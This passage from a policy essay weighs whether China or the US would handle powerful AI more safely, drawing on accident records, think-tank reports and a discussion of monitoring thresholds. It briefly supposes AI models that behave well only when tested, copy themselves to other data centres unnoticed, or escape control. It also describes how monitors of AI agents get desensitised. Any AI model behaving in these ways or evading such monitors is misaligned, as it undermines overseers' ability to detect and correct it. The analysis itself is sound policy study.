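The true number of incidents could still be lower for Chinese developers than for American ones. The British institute traced most of the violations in its test to one very capable American model, and Chinese models have generally been somewhat less capable. The two lists do not establish whether Chinese developers have had fewer incidents, about as many, or more.

### What companies can show about regimes

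Differences between companies in the same country are larger than the average difference between the countries. In the Future of Life Institute's ratings, Anthropic scores 2.01 points above xAI, while the American average is 1.04 points above the Chinese one. A company's leaders, its customers and the power of its models all affect how it handles safety. With only three Chinese companies in the comparison, we can't separate these effects from that of the regime.

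Outside scrutiny provides better evidence about regimes. Hugging Face could announce an attack before anyone knew who was responsible, journalists could press Meta, and METR could publish a different explanation from OpenAI's. An American firm made the Kimi K3 case public. If a Chinese agent broke into a foreign company, that company could speak out as Hugging Face did. A Chinese victim would have to consider how its government might react, so incidents inside China are probably easier to keep quiet.

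This scrutiny weakens even in the United States when the government itself uses the technology. The Future of Life Institute reports that Amodei was asked about Anthropic's possible role in an American military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the company's system.

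## Whether accident records predict how an authoritarian state would run a powerful AI system

AI's own accident record is short and contains no catastrophe, so people often use the accident records of older technologies to predict how an authoritarian state would run a much more powerful AI system. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley did this in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article that opens with Chernobyl. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington national security think tank. Drexel and Caleb Withers repeated the main claim in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a CNAS report on how AI might cause large losses of life or severe economic damage.

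### The argument from China's record

Together, the article and the report make an argument in five steps:

1. China's government is trying to speed up AI development and wants to lead the world by 2030.
2. It has often turned accidents into larger crises, because officials hide bad news from their superiors.
3. It censors information about accidents, so the public rarely demands change and firms have little reason to improve.
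4. These conditions will affect AI as they affected older technologies.
5. An AI catastrophe is therefore especially likely to start in China.

Drexel and Kelley call the effect of censorship "disaster amnesia" and think it explains why Chinese people are so hopeful about technology. They cite a survey in which nearly 80 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. They also argue that a country trying to catch up usually takes more risks than the country in the lead.

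They answer two objections. The first is that China regulates AI, and they reply that much of its regulation only keeps companies obedient and competitive. The second is that Chinese models are less advanced and so less dangerous, and they reply that developers can copy or steal a foreign model and strip out its safety features. They concede that the United States also faces a high risk of damaging failures, because it leads in developing new AI abilities.

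Drexel and Kelley's account of secrecy fits much of the evidence, including the Lanzhou leak and the missing records from Wuhan, but their account of safety is weaker. They write that the reforms after the Wenzhou train crash had limited effects, but China's high-speed railways have had no similar crash since. They also say the wreckage is still buried, although the authorities soon dug it up. Nearly all their Chinese examples are failures, and some, such as the one-child policy, were not accidents.

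They also give little support for the fourth step. AI differs from mines and reactors in several relevant ways, but they see "no reason to expect anything different" with AI.

### Replies from people who follow Chinese AI

Brian Tse makes the opposite case in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, a 2025 opinion article for Time. Tse runs Concordia AI, the Beijing research group that helped Shanghai AI Lab write its safety plan. He points out that Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo session on AI in April 2025 and warned of "unprecedented" risks. China's national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, and regulators have removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. The number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety more than doubled in a year.

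Tse also quotes Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for technology, who said at Davos in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence if the brakes are not under control. According to *AI Safety in China #19*, Concordia AI's newsletter, Ding also described AI as a possible "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people neglect. Chinese officials rarely use the phrase, and when they applied it to financial risks, concrete action tended to accompany it. A year earlier, in an interview with Wallach (2024) in *The State of AI Safety in China*, Tse and a colleague argued that international cooperation was quite possible because China already understood the risks.

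Some Chinese writers make the same comparison as Drexel and Kelley. A researcher at a state think tank asked in Global Times (2026), a party newspaper, how the world could avoid an AI "Chernobyl moment". He wanted leading developers to publish standard safety reports and outside evaluators to check the companies' own tests. Drexel was struck when Chinese scientists voiced concern about AI around the time of Britain's 2023 safety summit. He told Henshall and Gordon (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that officials might have approved the scientists' comments in advance. If they did, some of the government shared the concern.

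Concordia AI works with Chinese developers and favours cooperation, so it has a stake in this debate, as CNAS does. Tse's evidence shows that China's leaders recognise the danger, but it doesn't show that a warning would reach them. Drexel and Kelley point out that after SARS, the government spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up, but officials still withheld information when COVID-19 appeared. The removal of 3,500 products is also hard to interpret, because many Chinese AI rules concern political content.

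### Which parts of the record apply to AI

Old equipment, poorly trained workers and local officials who depended on mine owners for revenue contributed to the high death rates in China's small coal mines. These problems matter much less for AI, because the leading developers are few and well known and employ highly trained people. Drexel and Kelley themselves say that China produces more top AI engineers than any other country. Chinese mine deaths are therefore a poor guide to how often Chinese AI systems will fail.

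Suppressed bad news is more relevant. Suppose an engineer finds signs that a new model behaves well only when it detects a test. Reporting this could delay the launch for months, and the fault may never cause trouble. A plant manager who finds a cracked valve faces the same choice about whether to report it. But the test result may be easier to hide, because only two or three colleagues may understand it, while the next inspector might see the crack. Political deadlines could add to the pressure, as they did on China's railways.

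A lack of outside critics also matters, though censorship does not cover everything. In *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, an online discussion, someone who has taught at a Chinese university says that people there speak more freely than Westerners think and that the list of forbidden topics is short but includes criticism of the party and of Xi. A warning about a project that Xi had praised would therefore be unsafe to publish, even though a general essay on the dangers of AI may be safe.

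China's successes may be no better a guide. Its airlines became safe in an industry where everyone notices a crash and where regulators could copy detailed foreign rules. A dangerous AI model may work normally for months before anything goes wrong, and countries share few standards for testing one. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the former American national security adviser Jake Sullivan argues that counting missiles is much easier than discovering everything an algorithm can do. He adds that the IAEA has long experience policing the line between nuclear power and weapons, whereas a single AI model can serve both science and war.

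Governments could develop common standards, but safety methods are hard to share with a rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) examines earlier efforts to share nuclear safety technology. A history of contact helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate, while the lack of one hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Sheehan is more hopeful in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He admits that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to build it, but he would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

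Apart from the mine deaths and the airlines' success, most of the evidence is about how quickly people learn of a problem and whether they can act on it. On that evidence, an authoritarian state is at a disadvantage, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

### Alarms and thresholds

Computers can record everything an AI model does, so authoritarian leaders would not have to rely on a frightened engineer to report a fault. Flight recorders solved a similar problem for Chinese airlines. But a powerful system would produce far too many records for anyone to read, so engineers would need an automatic alarm, and someone would have to decide how sensitive to make it.

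*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how this choice between false alarms and missed threats troubles rulers who use AI to watch their citizens. If the system is too sensitive, the police harass innocent people and provoke anger. If it is not sensitive enough, real opponents escape. Because opponents are rare, even a good system mostly raises false alarms. If a million people include ten real threats, a system that is 99 percent accurate will flag about ten threats and 10,000 innocent people. Better technology can reduce the errors, but rulers still have to choose which kind they prefer.

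Officials also distort what the system reports. Local officials may suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate them when leaders demand vigilance. Anastasopoulos and Lian think this produces "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control and then abruptly loosens it, as China did when it abandoned its COVID-19 restrictions in December 2022. Officials can also misuse the system for their own ends. During a banking scandal in Henan province that year, they reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

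The article is about repression, but the same arithmetic applies to a program that watches an AI agent for dangerous actions. If the agent takes a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and the program wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, staff will have about 10,000 false alarms to check every day. A manager whose career depends on smooth operation will want to make the program less sensitive. An American manager may want the same thing to save money, but an outside auditor, a journalist or a former employee is more likely to expose him than in an authoritarian state. There, the program may be made more sensitive only after an accident, and it may then raise more alarms than anyone can check. Inspections of Chinese coal mines have followed a similar cycle.

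### Whether fear of losing power would make the party careful

Some observers think the Chinese Communist Party would be quicker than an American government to stop a dangerous AI. Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, told Patel in an interview (*Victor Shih*) that the party is afraid someone will use AI to take its power. He expects it to place people who can stop an AI system in government agencies and companies. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such people, because every major Chinese internet company does.

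*China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops this into an argument about AI that escapes human control. It argues that the more the party cares about keeping power, the stronger its motive to stop a system that might take that power away, however bad its other motives are. The post also cites signs that China will accept slower progress for the sake of other goals. For example, its government has turned down advanced American chips to support its own chip industry, and has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI, though neither was a safety measure.

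A reader commenting on *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025) writes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met a Politburo member who took the danger of an AI takeover very seriously. Hinton reportedly thought China was more likely to act than the United States. Drexel and Kelley had cited Hinton's departure from Google as a sign of American caution.

An authoritarian state could also reduce risk by allowing fewer projects. Suppose five rival companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. A single state project four times as dangerous as any one company would have an 8 percent chance, which is still lower. These numbers are invented. OscarD accepts that central control could reduce racing within China but thinks the effect would be fairly weak. China also currently has several competing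 developers.

The main problem with relying on the party's fear of losing power is that it gives the party much less reason to stop an AI that seems loyal and useful than one that openly defies it. When Patel asked what would make someone shut an AI down, Shih's first example was an AI that spread material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could control it. A model that quietly copied itself to another data centre might not worry a censor at all.

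Concentrated power also leaves fewer people who can object. If the leaders want a system to run, an official who could shut it down would have to contradict them to do so. The LessWrong post raises this problem, with Chernobyl as the example, and suggests that a worried employee in China would have to speak "up" to the party rather than "out" to the public. That works only if someone above the employee listens. The engineers at Ignalina spoke up in 1983, but the reactors kept running unchanged.

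### A company, a ministry or a secret programme

An authoritarian state could leave a powerful AI system with a regulated company, give it to a civilian ministry or put it in a secret military programme. Which accident records make the best comparison depends on that choice.

If a company ran the system, the closest precedent would be the record of private firms with government connections, such as Ruihai, whose owners had won over port officials in Tianjin. A leading AI company would need protection from higher officials, who might give it if they saw the company as a national champion. According to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a forum post about AI treaties, Chinese regulators commonly serve political or industry interests. In 2020 the securities regulator blocked a share sale by the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial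 regulation. The state can therefore stop a rich and popular company overnight, but its reason in that case was largely political.

A civilian ministry that built an AI system, used it and judged its safety would resemble China's Ministry of Railways before the Wenzhou crash, when the ministry both ran the railways and oversaw their safety. China's leaders know that the remedy is a separate regulator, but they set one up for the railways only after the crash.

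The closest comparisons for a secret military AI programme are the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the explosion at Nyonoksa, where the authorities kept doctors from learning what had happened to their patients. Armed forces also use AI in conditions that make accidents more likely. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) warns that a weapon on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. In 2022, the United States and China still required human decisions for nuclear weapons, but not for some of their ships' defences.

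Democracies also hide military accidents. Britain withheld the full report on the Windscale fire for 30 years. If the American or Chinese government took over its country's leading AI projects, outsiders would lose much of their ability to find and publish faults. A secret American project might resemble a secret Chinese one more closely than it resembles OpenAI or Anthropic today, although courts and Congress could still force some disclosure.

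### Failures that spread

In China's mines and on its railways, people could learn from one disaster and try to prevent the next. If the first serious AI failure is a catastrophe, a government's ability to make rapid reforms afterwards will be worth much less, and so will a democracy's ability to hold an independent inquiry. Near misses would matter more, because they give warning and do little harm, but China's laboratories have published almost no reports of them.

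An AI failure could also do more damage abroad than a mine explosion or a train crash. Jacob Stokes, a China specialist at CNAS, told Kine (2024) that a civilian AI system might accidentally shut down electricity grids or put satellites on a collision course. Beijing can shut hundreds of mines in Shanxi, but it may be unable to stop a model once its weights are public, because copies can run on private computers abroad. China Daily quotes an international safety report's warning that nobody can recall such models after release. Chinese companies strongly favour publishing them, according to Business Report's *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*.

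Competition pressures both governments to move quickly. OscarD points out that a country with a one-year lead can more easily pause for three months to work on safety than a country with a one-month lead. He expects any Chinese lead to be narrow, which would leave neither side much time for safety work. But an American lead improves safety only if the United States uses it to slow down.

The belief that China is careless can add to the danger. Tse complains that Americans use it to excuse their own haste. Drexel and Kelley conclude instead that the United States should restrict China's access to dangerous research, promote global safety standards and watch foreign laboratories for signs of trouble. CNAS also advises the American government to prepare for AI catastrophes that begin abroad, which would be sensible even if they were no more likely to begin in China than elsewhere. Sheehan, in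 the same Carnegie Endowment article, argues that talks could reduce the pressure to race by letting each country see the other's safety measures.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

Binding Chinese rules on severe risks would be a good reason to lower the estimate of danger, especially if developers had to publish their tests for dangerous abilities. One contributor to the online discussion of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* says the rules would need to be as strong as SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law. An anonymous source had claimed that DeepSeek secretly runs tests for dangerous abilities, but the contributor puts the chance that it secretly runs up-to-date ones at less than one in five. DeepSeek could show whether it does by publishing the results.

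It would be even more reassuring if Chinese developers regularly reported near misses that had hurt nobody and that no foreigner had discovered. A regulator that delayed a prestigious state project over a safety fault would also be a good sign, because it would show that officials can act on a warning despite political pressure. Speeches about safety should change the estimate very little, since a careless government could give them as easily as a careful one.

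The estimate should rise if the Chinese authorities hide a serious AI incident until a foreign victim or a leak reveals it, or if they punish a researcher for an accurate warning. It should also rise if a developer releases a model in time for a political anniversary despite failed tests, or if the leading projects move into the armed forces and out of public view. Similar behaviour by the American government would suggest that American AI is more dangerous than it now appears, and that the difference between the two countries is therefore smaller.
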